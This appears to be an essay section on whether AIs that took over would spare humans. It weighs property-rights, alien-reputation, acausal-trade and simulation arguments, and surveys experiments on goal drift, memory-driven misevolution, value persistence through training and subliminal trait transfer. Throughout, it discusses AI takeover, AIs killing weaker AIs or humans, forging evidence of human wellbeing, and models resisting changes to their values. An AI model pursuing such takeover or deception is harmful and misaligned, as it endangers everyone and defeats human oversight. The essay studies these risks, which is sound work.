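2. The stronger AIs consider taking everything humans own. The A AIs see that owners who stop being useful can lose everything.
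3. Filan objects that the A AIs are still useful, so they could accept a rule that protected only useful owners. Assadi replies that better AIs will eventually make them obsolete too. They will then have savings but no work, just like the humans.
4. The B AIs can expect the same thing to happen to them later. Both groups therefore want a rule that protects owners after they stop being useful.
5. The C AIs may never expect to become obsolete, but they employ the others or trade with them. If the weaker AIs feared for their savings, they might strike or demand higher pay, which could cost the C AIs more than the humans' property was worth.

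The fifth step is the least secure. Filan supposes that the strongest AIs do 60% of the work and weaker ones do the rest. The strongest could kill the weaker AIs and use the weaker AIs' computers to run more copies of themselves. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs could destroy those computers first, though he and Filan agree that nobody knows how well protected the computers would be. He adds that small AIs may always be best for simple, repetitive work, so the C AIs would have to build replacements. But they could build ones that owned nothing and had no wish to save, which would solve the problem of a strike.

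### Could AIs leave humans out?

AIs might agree to take property from humans but never from one another. Only humans would be unprotected, so even an obsolete AI would not have to fear losing its property. Assadi replies that most divisions between groups don't lead to war, and that the rivals could instead be mixed groups of humans and AIs. He thinks AIs would be more likely to unite against humans if humans had given them a common grievance by denying them rights.

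Filan compares this to people killing pigs without worrying that they are setting a precedent for how AIs will treat humans. Assadi says that most people have never thought about the precedent, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming. He also says that animals don't follow a rule against killing, so people who kill them aren't breaking a shared agreement. Filan observes that most people who work on AI risk have thought about more powerful minds and still aren't vegetarian. This is informal evidence, but it suggests that knowing you might be treated the same way isn't always enough to change how you treat less powerful beings.

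Humans might also be unable to take part in the kinds of agreement AIs make. Assadi compares AIs and humans to Amazon and someone selling ice cream on a beach. The seller may never understand Amazon's contracts or software, but Amazon doesn't steal the ice cream. However, the seller can call on police and courts, which humans would lack after a takeover. The comparison shows that an unequal system can include weaker members, but not that the stronger ones would keep including them without outside enforcement.

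AIs might also stop becoming obsolete, either because technology reaches its limits or because AIs upgrade themselves instead of being replaced by new models. Assadi thinks the limits are far away, and that even after basic science was complete, the economy could keep changing along with fashions and ways of running companies. An AI that was perfect for one kind of work could therefore still lose its job. He also asks why humans couldn't upgrade themselves if AIs could. Filan expects upgrading humans to be harder, because developers can design AIs to be easy to upgrade, while human brains evolved without any such plan.

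Assadi's reply works better for centuries than for millions of years. An AI that expects many more rounds of progress has good reason to protect obsolete owners, because it could become obsolete too. After the last major improvement, that reason would be much weaker, so human property could become less secure. Changing fashions might still put some AIs out of work, but an AI that could learn the new job would be at less risk.

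AIs could also gain a new ability to coordinate that made the old property system unnecessary. Filan compares this with language, which let humans cooperate in ways that other animals can't. He suggests that AIs might run accurate simulations of one another before making a deal, but he expects some new methods to be beyond human understanding. Assadi doubts that AIs will become perfectly transparent to each other, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Even an enforcer that the AIs built together might contain a back door hidden by one of them.

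In the interview, Assadi offers four replies to Filan:

- There may be no new leap in coordination.
- Large differences in ability haven't stopped Amazon and the ice cream seller from sharing a property system.
- If only some AIs make the leap, the others will fear losing their property after the humans do.
- Humans may be able to upgrade themselves and join in.

More leaps might help humans, since AIs that had made one leap could still worry about being left behind by the next. Filan thinks it would be a strange coincidence if exactly one leap remained. But AIs could eventually make the last leap. Assadi would then have to rely on the strongest AIs still needing the labour of weaker ones, as in the fifth step of his argument.

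A large population of AIs gives each one a reason to value property rights, but it also makes it more likely that at least one will seize human property. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5% chance of doing so. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one seizure is 39% with 100 AIs and more than 99% with 1,000. Filan also imagines that one seizure would make others more likely. Assadi calls the possibility of a chain reaction "somewhat concerning", but suggests that AIs might police each other to protect the system. The AIs would therefore have to keep the most reckless among them under control.

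If a single AI dominates, no one else is left to worry that taking human property sets a precedent. Assadi accepts that property rights would give humans little protection from one AI that quickly overtook the rest of the world and could supply all its own needs. He puts the chance of a software explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, at 5–10%. The same problem arises if a group of AIs takes power by force, since the takeover will already have shown that human property isn't safe. His argument is much stronger for AIs that grow rich within the existing system and never break it.

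### Could people live on their property for thousands of years?

Even a lasting property system might not let humans keep everything. Assadi thinks it was economically rational, though not necessarily just, for Thomas Jefferson to press Native Americans to give up most of their land in exchange for farming tools and training. When Filan asks about a war that destroys 10% of human property, Assadi says such a war would be much more likely if humans denied AIs property rights. He expects future wars and revolutions in which some owners lose their property, but distinguishes this from losing everything.

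Repeated partial losses can add up to almost total loss. If AIs took a tenth of human property every century and the rest didn't grow, humans would have 35% left after 1,000 years and about 0.003% after 10,000 years. But property usually earns something. Losing a tenth every century is like paying an extra tax of about 0.1% a year, and losing half is like paying about 0.7%. Property that grew by 2% a year after other taxes could recover from either. It couldn't recover from losing nine-tenths every century, since it would shrink by about a quarter each century even if humans spent nothing.

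People also have to live off their property. Suppose it earns a yearly return r, AIs tax its value at a yearly rate t, and the cost of living rises at a yearly rate g. To live off it forever, people need property worth at least 1/(r − t − g) times their current yearly living costs. The table uses a return of 3% and a tax of 1%.

| Yearly rise in the cost of living | Property needed to live on forever |
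|---|---|
| 0% | 50 years' living costs |
| 1% | 100 years' living costs |
| 1.9% | 1,000 years' living costs |
| 2% or more | No amount is enough |

Starting out rich helps little if living costs keep rising faster than the after-tax return on property. If living costs rose by 3% a year and the return was 2%, property worth 100 years of initial living costs would run out after about 69 years. Property worth a million years of those costs would last only about 920. No economy could keep growing at these rates for millions of years, but growth could last long enough for humans to run out of money.

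Prices might rise if AIs competed with people for land, energy and matter. Humans could protect themselves by owning a habitat and its power supply, rather than shares they had to sell to buy food and air, because they would then already own most of what they needed. A tax based on market value could still force them out. If people earned $1 a year from land that could earn an AI $1,000, the land might sell for about $33,000 at a 3% return. A 1% annual tax would then cost them more than $300 a year, and they would have to sell even though nobody had broken a property rule.

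Humans wouldn't necessarily die if they were forced to sell. The new owner might pay enough for a habitat somewhere else. Growing food takes much more energy than human bodies use, but people could still sell most of Earth's sunlight and live on the rest. They would be in danger if AIs could tax the habitat too, or raise the price of repairs that humans couldn't do themselves.

A shrinking human share of the world's wealth could make people safer, because AIs would gain less by taking it. Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually, since they will earn higher wages and invest them. If humans owned only a billionth of the world's wealth, even a small loss of trust among AIs could outweigh the gain from seizing it. But that share would still have to cover the cost of keeping everyone alive.

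Secure property rights also do nothing for someone who has no property. A person could gamble away an inheritance or lose it in a bad investment, and a growing population would divide the same holdings among more people. If the population doubled every century while its total property stayed the same, the average share after 1,000 years would be less than a thousandth of the original. People could put their property in a common fund that nobody was allowed to sell, but AIs would have to enforce that restriction, even when other AIs wanted to buy and the humans living at the time wanted to sell.

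## Arguments from outside parties: aliens, distant traders and simulators

An AI could still have reason to keep humans who had nothing left to trade if somebody else would reward it for doing so. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that people couldn't punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. A more powerful outsider might be able to, such as an alien civilisation that the AI will one day meet, a distant party that it can predict but never contact, or someone running a simulation in which it lives. The AI only has to think that such an outsider might exist, so it could stop sparing humans if it came to think otherwise.

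### Strangers the AI may meet

Nobody has seen any sign of aliens. Robin Hanson and his colleagues explain this with the "grabby aliens" model, in which some civilisations spread quickly through space, but are rare and so young that the light from their expansion hasn't reached Earth yet. The model estimates how common these civilisations are, partly from the number of unlikely steps between lifeless matter and intelligence. If humans appeared early in the universe's history, other civilisations will probably appear later, and an AI spreading from Earth might meet one within hundreds of millions of years. The model depends on disputed assumptions about how typical humans are as observers and whether advanced civilisations expand at all, but an AI could prepare for a meeting without being sure of one.

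A 2026 argument for "preserving progenitors" starts from that possible meeting. The strangers would want to know whether they could coexist with the AI. If it had killed its makers, they might conclude that it kills whatever gets in its way, and attack it or refuse to trade. They might also be loyal to their own makers and punish an AI that had murdered its makers. Keeping humans alive as a precaution would take few resources, and the AI could learn more before deciding whether to do something as irreversible as killing them.

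Sparing humans as a precaution might require too little of the AI to impress anyone. A billionaire who gives away a tiny part of a fortune reveals little about their character, so the AI might have to treat humans generously to earn a good reputation. Outside parties also might not care how the AI treats humans. Australia objects to Japanese whaling but remains a close partner of Japan, and aliens might care no more about humans than most governments care about whales.

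Reputation would also matter less if AIs could inspect each other's minds, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. But an AI might not risk letting a stranger that could be more advanced inspect its mind, and might not trust what the stranger showed it in return. Living humans would be evidence that the AI could offer without exposing its mind.

This motive could lapse in several ways. The AI might meet a civilisation run by another AI that had killed its own makers and had no objection to others doing the same. One such meeting wouldn't end the motive if the AI still expected to meet others, but each meeting would reduce its uncertainty about what strangers want. The AI might also find nobody, and once the expansion of the universe had isolated the Milky Way's group of galaxies, no visitor could arrive from outside the group.

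Faked evidence could end the AI's motive to spare humans much sooner. Distant observers might be unable to distinguish contented humans from a forged record of them, or from people whose brains the AI had rewired to make them smile. The AI could then kill everyone and keep the forgery. If observers expected forgeries, they would ignore the evidence, and even an honest AI would gain nothing by looking after people. The reply is that an honest AI would want to invite inspectors and leave durable records, but the argument's proponent regards this as one of its weaker points. The proponent doesn't claim that an AI is likely to follow the policy, and describes it as a conditional and temporary reprieve, possibly in circumstances that people would hardly consider worth living in.

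### Trading without contact

In acausal trade, the two parties never exchange a message. Suppose a distant civilisation values human lives and the AI wants paperclips. The civilisation works out how such AIs behave, and makes ten stars' worth of paperclips if it predicts that the AI will spare humans forever. The AI gives up one star by sparing them.

Whether the AI accepts depends on its decision theory, its method for choosing between actions. An AI that follows causal decision theory considers only what its actions will cause. Nothing it does on Earth can change a decision made beyond its reach, so it declines and takes the star. It might spare humans to impress future visitors, but it would stop when it no longer expected any.

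Other theories treat the AI's choice and the civilisation's prediction as linked. If the prediction is right with probability q, an AI that spares humans can expect 10q stars' worth of paperclips, and one that kills them can expect 10(1 − q) + 1. Sparing them is better when q is above 55%.

Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. An AI using it might spare humans because sparing them would be a sign that the distant civilisation had kept its side of the trade. But it might instead kill them if it saw ruthlessness as a sign that it was the kind of agent that survives. Functional decision theory recommends the choice that would turn out best if every agent that reasoned in the same way made it. An AI using this theory has the strongest motive to spare its makers, since similar AIs elsewhere would then be more likely to show restraint too.

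Soares warns against mistaking such an AI for a friendly one. If the distant civilisation would reward the AI whether or not it spared humans, or couldn't tell a faithful AI from a treacherous one, the AI would get more paperclips by killing humans.

Acausal trade could in principle protect humans for longer than a deal with visitors. In an ordinary deal, the AI can take what it was promised and then cheat. In acausal trade, the other side predicts everything the AI will ever do, so it would give nothing to an AI that planned to kill humans after a million years. The isolation of the galaxies wouldn't matter, because the traders never had any contact. However, the AI and its successors would have to keep believing in trading partners they could never observe, and keep a decision theory that made those partners relevant.

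The motive to spare humans might also arise too late. A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), an essay about simulated AIs, notes that an AI gives up the most by sparing humans during and just after takeover, when it may not yet be good at predicting distant minds. If humans survived those years for some other reason, acausal trade could begin to protect them afterwards.

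### A promise made before the AI knows where it is

The essay's author, David Matolcsi, proposes a way to make an AI's restraint outlast its reason for it. He imagines that some human civilisation does succeed in building AI that shares its goals, and comes to control many stars. It uses a small part of that wealth to simulate worlds like ours in which a misaligned AI takes over. A newly powerful AI in our own world couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations. The test would go as follows:

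1. The AI takes over and prevents anyone from building a dangerous rival, but otherwise leaves people unharmed.
2. Before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, it rewrites its own code so that it will never harm humans, and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
3. The simulators check that the change will also bind the AI's successors.
4. They reveal themselves and give the AI ten real planets. An AI that harmed people, or tried to test whether it was in a simulation before rewriting itself, would get a computer to run on at best.

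Suppose sparing humans gains the AI ten planets if it is in the simulation and loses it one planet if the world is real. If p is the chance that it is in the simulation, the AI can expect to gain 10p planets and lose 1 − p, so it should spare humans when p is above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

| Chance that the AI is in the simulation | Expected gain from sparing humans, in planets | Expected loss, in planets | Would an AI that hadn't bound itself spare them? |
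|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 10% | 1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 9% | 0.9 | 0.91 | No |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.99 | No |

Matolcsi expects the AI to move down this table as it spreads through space, because simulators would be unlikely to simulate so much of the universe. It might move down faster, because if it rewrote itself and nobody appeared with ten planets, it would have good evidence that it wasn't in this kind of test. Its original reason for sparing humans could therefore disappear within years, leaving only the change to its code to protect them.

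Under the proposal, an AI that has already won would have a selfish reason to bind itself. But it would still have to change its own goals in a way that lasted through every later redesign. Matolcsi accepts that this would basically require the AI to solve the problem its developers had failed to solve, and he would give it as much time as it needed.

The wording of the promise also matters, because an AI that had promised only not to interfere with people on Earth might not help them leave when the brightening Sun made the planet unlivable.

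Some AIs might not need to rewrite themselves. Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows whatever plan would have seemed best before it learned which situation it was in. If that plan was to spare humans even if the world turned out to be real, the AI would still spare them after learning that it was. The commenters disagree about whether this is rational. One cares only about the real world and sees no reason to act for the sake of worlds that turned out not to exist.

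Another commenter says an AI could avoid the promise altogether by leaving humans alive until it could investigate the trade properly, then killing them if no reward was available. By then the early delay would be over, and the AI would gain little by killing them, so a small chance of a large reward could still restrain it. If the reward were a billion planets for giving up one, a chance of about one in a billion would be enough.

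### Would anybody pay?

Matolcsi was answering an earlier essay in which Soares argued that humans can't trick a superintelligence into sparing them. Soares thought an AI would recognise the real world by its enormous computing power and by details that are hard to fake, such as the way a stock market reacts to superintelligent trading. Matolcsi agrees that present-day humans couldn't fool it, but thinks a civilisation that controls whole galaxies could fool a young AI.

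Soares also saw no reason why simulators would reward kindness to humans rather than something else, such as skill in achieving goals. There could be so many possible simulators, with such different wishes, that their demands cancel out. Matolcsi replies that the descendants of humans are the most likely to simulate Earth at this point in its history.

In the comments, Soares raises a more serious difficulty based on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which history constantly splits into branches and humans who fail in one branch may succeed in another. Perhaps our chance of success is already as low as the chance of winning 75 coin tosses in a row. There would then be about 4 × 10²² times as much failure as success, and the survivors couldn't offer even one star for each doomed world if they gave away everything they had. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are nearly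 that bad. He would also count branches that split from ours up to 200 years ago, and other commenters would include aliens, who could all agree to rescue one another through a vast insurance pool.

The two men discussed a bet on the question, and Soares conceded part of it before they settled the terms. He had argued that simulators would waste their efforts on AIs that no civilisation had built, but he came to accept that they could instead watch for real civilisations in their own territory that were about to build a misaligned AI. He saw no need for these simulators to hide, because they could reveal themselves after the takeover and buy the humans from the AI. He calls this a "sale to local aliens", and expects the results to be weird rather than nice because most buyers would be acting on a whim. He concedes that a meaningful share might be honouring something like an insurance contract.

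A sale would end the AI's power over humans, so it would no longer matter whether the AI would keep sparing them. Humans would then depend on the buyer, whose reasons for keeping them could also change. Matolcsi still wants to run simulations of worlds that never existed, in case an AI discovers that there are no friendly aliens within reach. The AI would then have no buyer for humans, but the possibility that it is in a simulation might still protect them.

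Humans could also lose interest in rewarding the AI. One commenter objects that nothing people promise today can bind their descendants, or even themselves, once they are safe. Matolcsi shares the worry, since after a million safe years, giving up ten planets to save one might look like a bad bargain. But he compares the promise to a child's solemn promise to spend one part in a hundred million of his money on action figures, which he thinks a rich adult would usually keep. If the AI thought it had only a 50% chance of being rewarded, the chance that it was in a simulation would have to be above 1 in 6, instead of 1 in 11, for it to cooperate.

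### What the buyer wants

A misaligned AI that expects to sell humans will keep them in whatever form it thinks buyers want. Matolcsi would pay roughly ten planets for leaving humanity alone, minus a deduction for anyone killed during the takeover, and up to ten more for improvements to Earth. If the AI killed everyone but ran conscious digital copies of them, he would pay only about two. A buyer with these preferences gives the AI a reason to keep people physically alive.

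Other buyers might be content with much less. In the comments on Redwood Research's notes, a critic of Greenblatt imagines aliens who find humans intellectually interesting and would rather have a perfect stored copy of humanity than a population that had lived for millions of years in poor conditions. If the AI had to wait 100 million years for a buyer, living humans would go through about four million generations and might become quite unlike the people alive at takeover, while a well-preserved copy would be unchanged.

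The critic also thinks that copies would appeal to the widest range of buyers. An AI with good enough records could rebuild humans, and even the solar system, for a customer who wanted them. It would lose only the customers who required the original people to have stayed alive. More bidders could also raise the price.

| What the buyer would pay for | What the AI could keep | Reason to keep people alive in the meantime |
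|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about humans | Stored scans and records | None once the scans are complete |
| Humans to revive and look after | Stored scans | None once the scans are complete |
| Proof that the AI treats weaker beings well | Living humans, or a convincing forgery | Lasts until the AI can forge the proof |
| Human lives that continue without a break | Living humans, or running copies if the buyer accepts them | Lasts as long as the AI expects payment |

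Greenblatt expects the AI to run its copies of people if it has any motive to, because running them would take so few resources. He also thinks that keeping people physically alive would take only slightly more resources than copying them, since both scanning and sheltering people would require rounding them up. He would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that humans considered about as bad as death.

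His reply is strongest when the AI doesn't know who the buyer will be. The AI could store scans for one kind of customer and also look after living people for another. A small chance of meeting a buyer who wanted uninterrupted lives could justify the small extra effort. But if the AI became convinced that every likely buyer would accept scans, it would need a different reason to keep people alive, even if they used few resources.

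If a buyer paid the AI only once, for past restraint, the AI would then have no reason to keep sparing people. To protect them after that, the buyer would have to take them away from the AI, keep paying for as long as they lived, or predict the AI's later behaviour well enough to refuse to pay an AI that would eventually kill them.

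## Experiments on present AI systems: do values persist and pass to the next model?

An AI that had a reason to spare humans would have to keep that reason through long stretches of work and further training, then pass it on to its successors. Researchers have tested all three on a small scale in language models. Their experiments last for hours or a few rounds of training, and most involve goals such as making money or liking cats. They can show how a goal gets lost and which way it tends to shift, but not what a superintelligence would want after centuries. None tests whether an AI would go on caring about humans who could no longer reward it, correct it or switch it off.

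### Keeping a goal through a long task

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put several language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them to maximise its profits. Over 30 rounds, each representing three months of trading, the models received messages urging them to care about pollution instead, such as a report of heavy metals in the groundwater. Across 10 runs per model, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other newer models kept to the profit goal almost perfectly. Only GPT-4o mini, an older model, drifted from it.

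Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, first used the simulation a year earlier, running each test 20 times on four older models. They measured drift on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that put 80% of its money into suitable shares when left alone, but only 60% under pressure, scored 0.2. When the instructions stated the profit goal, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. All four drifted much less when the instructions added that profit was their only goal.

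Menon and colleagues used an even firmer version of those instructions, which may help explain why the newer models did so well. But GPT-4o mini had the same instructions and still drifted, so the newer models seem steadier.

Agents had more trouble returning to a goal after setting it aside. In another of the 2025 tests, the agents' final goal was to reduce emissions, but they had to pursue profits first to build up the fund. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. Its buying never drifted from the final goal in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds of pursuing profits. The models were more likely to fail by keeping old shares they should have sold than by buying the wrong new ones. An AI that had spared humans could similarly fail them through inaction, such as by letting a habitat's air supply break down, without deciding to harm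 anyone.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-chasing rounds with meaningless filler of the same length. Most models then drifted much less, so the length of the task wasn't the main cause. When the researchers filled those rounds with examples of the agent giving nonsense replies, drift grew with the number of examples. They suspect that agents tend to copy whatever they appear to have been doing so far. Most of the correlations behind this idea weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

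Copying became a bigger problem when one model took over from another. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini run the fund until it had drifted, then gave a newer model the record of its decisions along with the original instructions. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure on their own, usually continued the drift and took it further. Some other models worked out the correct goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently did so. In the hardest version, GPT-4o mini had also gone through a long change of goals before the handover, and only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered.

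Successor AIs might inherit records in the same way. If an earlier AI had gradually begun to neglect humans, its successors could treat the neglect as normal, even if their stated goal was to look after people.

The problem was smaller in a second simulation, set in a hospital emergency room, where most of the newer models recovered after taking over. Their instructions were to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, but they also received messages urging them to put the sickest first. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying in each round. Most of the newer models still put insured patients first. This counts as a success by the study's measure, although a stable goal protects people only if the goal favours them.

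Models can also drift more readily towards some values than others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three programming agents 12 tasks in a row, with instructions that ranked one value above another, such as speed above security. Comments in the code argued for the opposite ranking. When GPT-5 mini was told to favour speed, it broke the instructions more and more often, and by the ninth task it was breaking them in all 10 runs. It drifted little when the instructions favoured security and the comments argued for speed.

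GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 seem to have drifted towards values their training had already made strong. The third agent, Grok Code Fast 1, gave up privacy under pressure, which the other two almost never did. The study covers only three pairs of values, all involving security or privacy, so the results might differ for other values.

If concern for humans were one of an AI's strongest values, this kind of drift would pull the AI back towards it. But the concern people hope to find in a misaligned AI is usually slight, and an AI seems more likely to drift away from a slight concern than towards it.

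The agents in these tests started each run afresh, but some agents keep a memory of past work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested several models with and without such a memory. None gave an unsafe response without it, but they became less safe once they had it, and some exploited shortcuts that had coincided with past success. In one setting the change came suddenly, after particular incidents, which would give people little warning. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) found that agents that behaved well at first began to behave badly when breaking their rules was repeatedly rewarded, and that the habit could spread from one agent to others.

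Redwood Research has described a hypothetical scenario in which something similar happens outside the laboratory, as the memories that agents accumulate in use push them into misalignment.

### Surviving further training

Unlike a memory, further training changes the model itself. Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text (pretraining) and then shape its behaviour in post-training. An AI that kept improving itself after a takeover might go through many more rounds of both.

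In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour could withstand training in bad behaviour. They first used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to strengthen traits such as honesty, fairness and concern for human welfare. They then trained that model, and another that hadn't had the earlier training, to give bad medical advice.

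| Test, with higher scores for better behaviour | Points lost without the earlier training | Points lost with it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering medical questions | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Avoiding misaligned behaviour in general | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Answering questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models got much worse at medicine, as intended, but the model with the earlier training kept far more of its good behaviour in other areas. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that the other model hadn't gone through this stage of reinforcement learning at all, so a large amount of reinforcement learning might have the same effect whatever traits it rewarded. They call the evidence preliminary.

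Later training can weaken earlier values even when it isn't harmful. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), agents trained to be safe kept an average of 84% of their safety gains after a second round of training that rewarded only helpfulness. If every later round also kept 84% of what remained, only 17% would be left after ten rounds. Nobody knows whether losses would compound this way, because the experiment stopped after one.

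Values learned in pretraining may last longer than values added later. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models whose pretraining text included favourable accounts of AI behaviour with models whose text did not. The first group remained better aligned even after all the models had gone through the same post-training, which included 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that fine-tuning, a short course of extra training, quickly erased behaviour learned from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining was far more robust. So a concern for humans that an AI absorbed from human writing during pretraining might outlast one that its developers added afterwards.

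Even training on an unrelated subject can weaken the effects of safety training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained models on 60,000 texts about chemistry after their safety training. All the models' values weakened, though those trained on the intended values from the start of pretraining still scored best. Attempts to get the models to misbehave succeeded 20% to 60% of the time, up from about 2%, and the early training gave no clear protection against them. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 of the original safety examples, the rate returned to about 2%.

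The repair was easy, but someone had to choose to make it. After a takeover, an AI would have to keep rehearsing its concern for humans while it learned other things, and it might not do so if that concern was slight.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) reports the test closest to a world without human power. Simple simulated learners first learned rules of conduct from humans, then moved to a setting that rewarded only finishing the task. After 500 rounds in that setting, one group's chance of breaking a rule had risen from below 0.7% to 99.9%. Learners of this kind broke the rules more than 99% of the time after meeting each situation five times, even at the slowest of four learning speeds. But a network that kept replaying its earlier lessons broke them at most 0.01% of the time, both before and after training in the new setting.

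These learners could not foresee what the new rewards would do to them. A more capable AI might, and by Omohundro's argument it would then try to protect its goals. Arike and colleagues note that some language models have already tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to. The experiment is therefore better evidence about an AI that doesn't anticipate losing its goals than about one that does.

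### Passing values to the next model

AIs already help to make their successors. Developers use earlier models to write or rank the examples that train newer ones, as Roe, Sanderson and colleagues point out in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026). Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, said in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind that figure. People still supervise this work, so they have a chance to notice a successor with the wrong values, but after a takeover only AIs could check.

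Some of what passes between models is hard to see. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated an effect they call subliminal learning, which *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes in four steps:

1. Researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of cats.
2. They ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.
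3. They train a second model, the student, on the teacher's answers.
4. They ask the student about animals, and it turns out to favour cats too.

The effect is most reliable when teacher and student began as the same model. An AI's more capable successor would probably be a different model, and the evidence on transfer between different models conflicts. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a liking for cats, dogs or tigers did not pass from one model to another of a different make. For example, the student named dogs 5.2% of the time after the training, compared with 10.1% before.

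Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. They trained many students on numbers generated by teachers that liked a particular animal. They counted a student as a success if it became more likely to name that animal than any of the comparison students, whose teachers had no such preference. The first three rows below are for Pythia, a family of small research models.

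| Teacher and student | Share of runs that succeeded | Typical rise in the chance of naming the animal, when it did |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting point, but pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting point and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

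A second method worked more consistently. The student wrote ordinary text and learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next word. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. One small Pythia model passed it to every larger one up to about 17 times its size, but picked up little from any of them. Each AI in a line of successors would usually be stronger than the last, so this result is mildly encouraging. But a preference for bears in a small model is very different from care for humans in a superintelligence.

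Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. In one test, they trained a student on the output of a teacher with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same opening instruction as in training, up from 8.9% before training. Without that instruction, the figure was 12.9%. The effect also disappeared when they retrained the whole student instead of a small add-on to it. Tang and colleagues did get the effect with whole-model training, though in a much smaller model.

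So an AI couldn't count on accidentally passing its care for humans to a differently built successor. It would have to pass that care on deliberately and check that the successor had it. It might also pass on traits it didn't intend to. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied 30 traits and found that models tend to pass on related ones together, although it tested only pairs of models that had started out identical.

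Roe and colleagues tracked traits through a series of models. They gave the first model one of seven traits, including superstitious optimism and contempt for human nature. That model wrote the training examples for the second, the second wrote them for the third, and so on. In most of their tests, each new model started as a copy of the original without the trait, so the trait could pass on only through the examples.

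Traits usually held steady or faded. In one set of 270 trials, only 12 produced a trait that grew clearly stronger. Small changes in the setup could decide the result. Superstitious optimism grew in some runs that started with 24 examples, but it almost vanished by the sixth generation when there were 26. With enough examples, a trait could last for at least 20 generations.

The exception was a method in which each model continued training from the previous one and learned to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. Traits then often grew stronger, in some runs to an extreme, but this tended to damage the models in other ways. In one of the ordinary tests, the superstitious model ended up replying almost entirely in lucky emojis, and the AI grader gave it close to full marks for superstition. Concern for humans could likewise grow stronger while turning into something humans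 wouldn't recognise.

Fading is the more obvious danger for people who depend on an AI's care, and the 20-generation result is somewhat reassuring. But the researchers chose the trait and deliberately planted it, and it never had to pass to a new kind of mind. Twenty generations are also too few to reveal a slow loss. If each handover had a 0.1% chance of ending an AI's concern for humans, that concern would probably be gone within 1,000 handovers, but it would have a 98% chance of surviving the first 20.

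## The historical record: how long stronger parties have kept protections for weaker ones

No AI has ever ruled over humans, so people who disagree about what one would do often argue from historical cases. Governments have promised land to peoples they could easily defeat, and they have protected forests. Some of these arrangements have lasted much longer than any experiment on a language model, and a few are well over a century old.

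People who expect the worst tend to cite conquests as precedents. In the AXRP interview, Filan mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who points to advanced societies that killed less advanced ones and took what they owned. Assadi replies with conquests in which the losers kept much of their property. We can't estimate from either kind of case how likely an AI is to spare humans, but we can use them to study why earlier protections failed, since some of the same causes could arise under an AI.

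### Treaties the United States could break

As the United States grew, it became strong enough to break its treaties with Native American nations whenever it liked. The treaties are therefore an example of how a commitment problem can develop over several generations.

In 1785, the Treaty of Hopewell set borders between the United States and the Cherokee Nation and made American settlers on Cherokee land subject to Cherokee law. The New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Cherokee Removal* describes how U.S. officials then urged the Cherokees to give up hunting and live like American farmers. Many did, and the Cherokees set up courts and a republican government and published newspapers in their own language. But cotton growers wanted their land, prospectors found gold on it, and many white southerners refused to accept Cherokees as equals. When the Cherokees adopted a written constitution in 1827, Georgians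 who wanted them gone became even more hostile.

The Cherokees lost their land despite winning in the U.S. Supreme Court. According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia*, the state had sentenced Samuel Worcester, a missionary, to four years' hard labour for living among the Cherokees without its permission. In 1832, the Court struck down Georgia's laws over Cherokee territory and affirmed that the Cherokees owned it. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson didn't enforce it, writing to a general that the decision "fell still born". Public criticism helped to get Worcester a pardon, but it didn't save the Cherokees' land.

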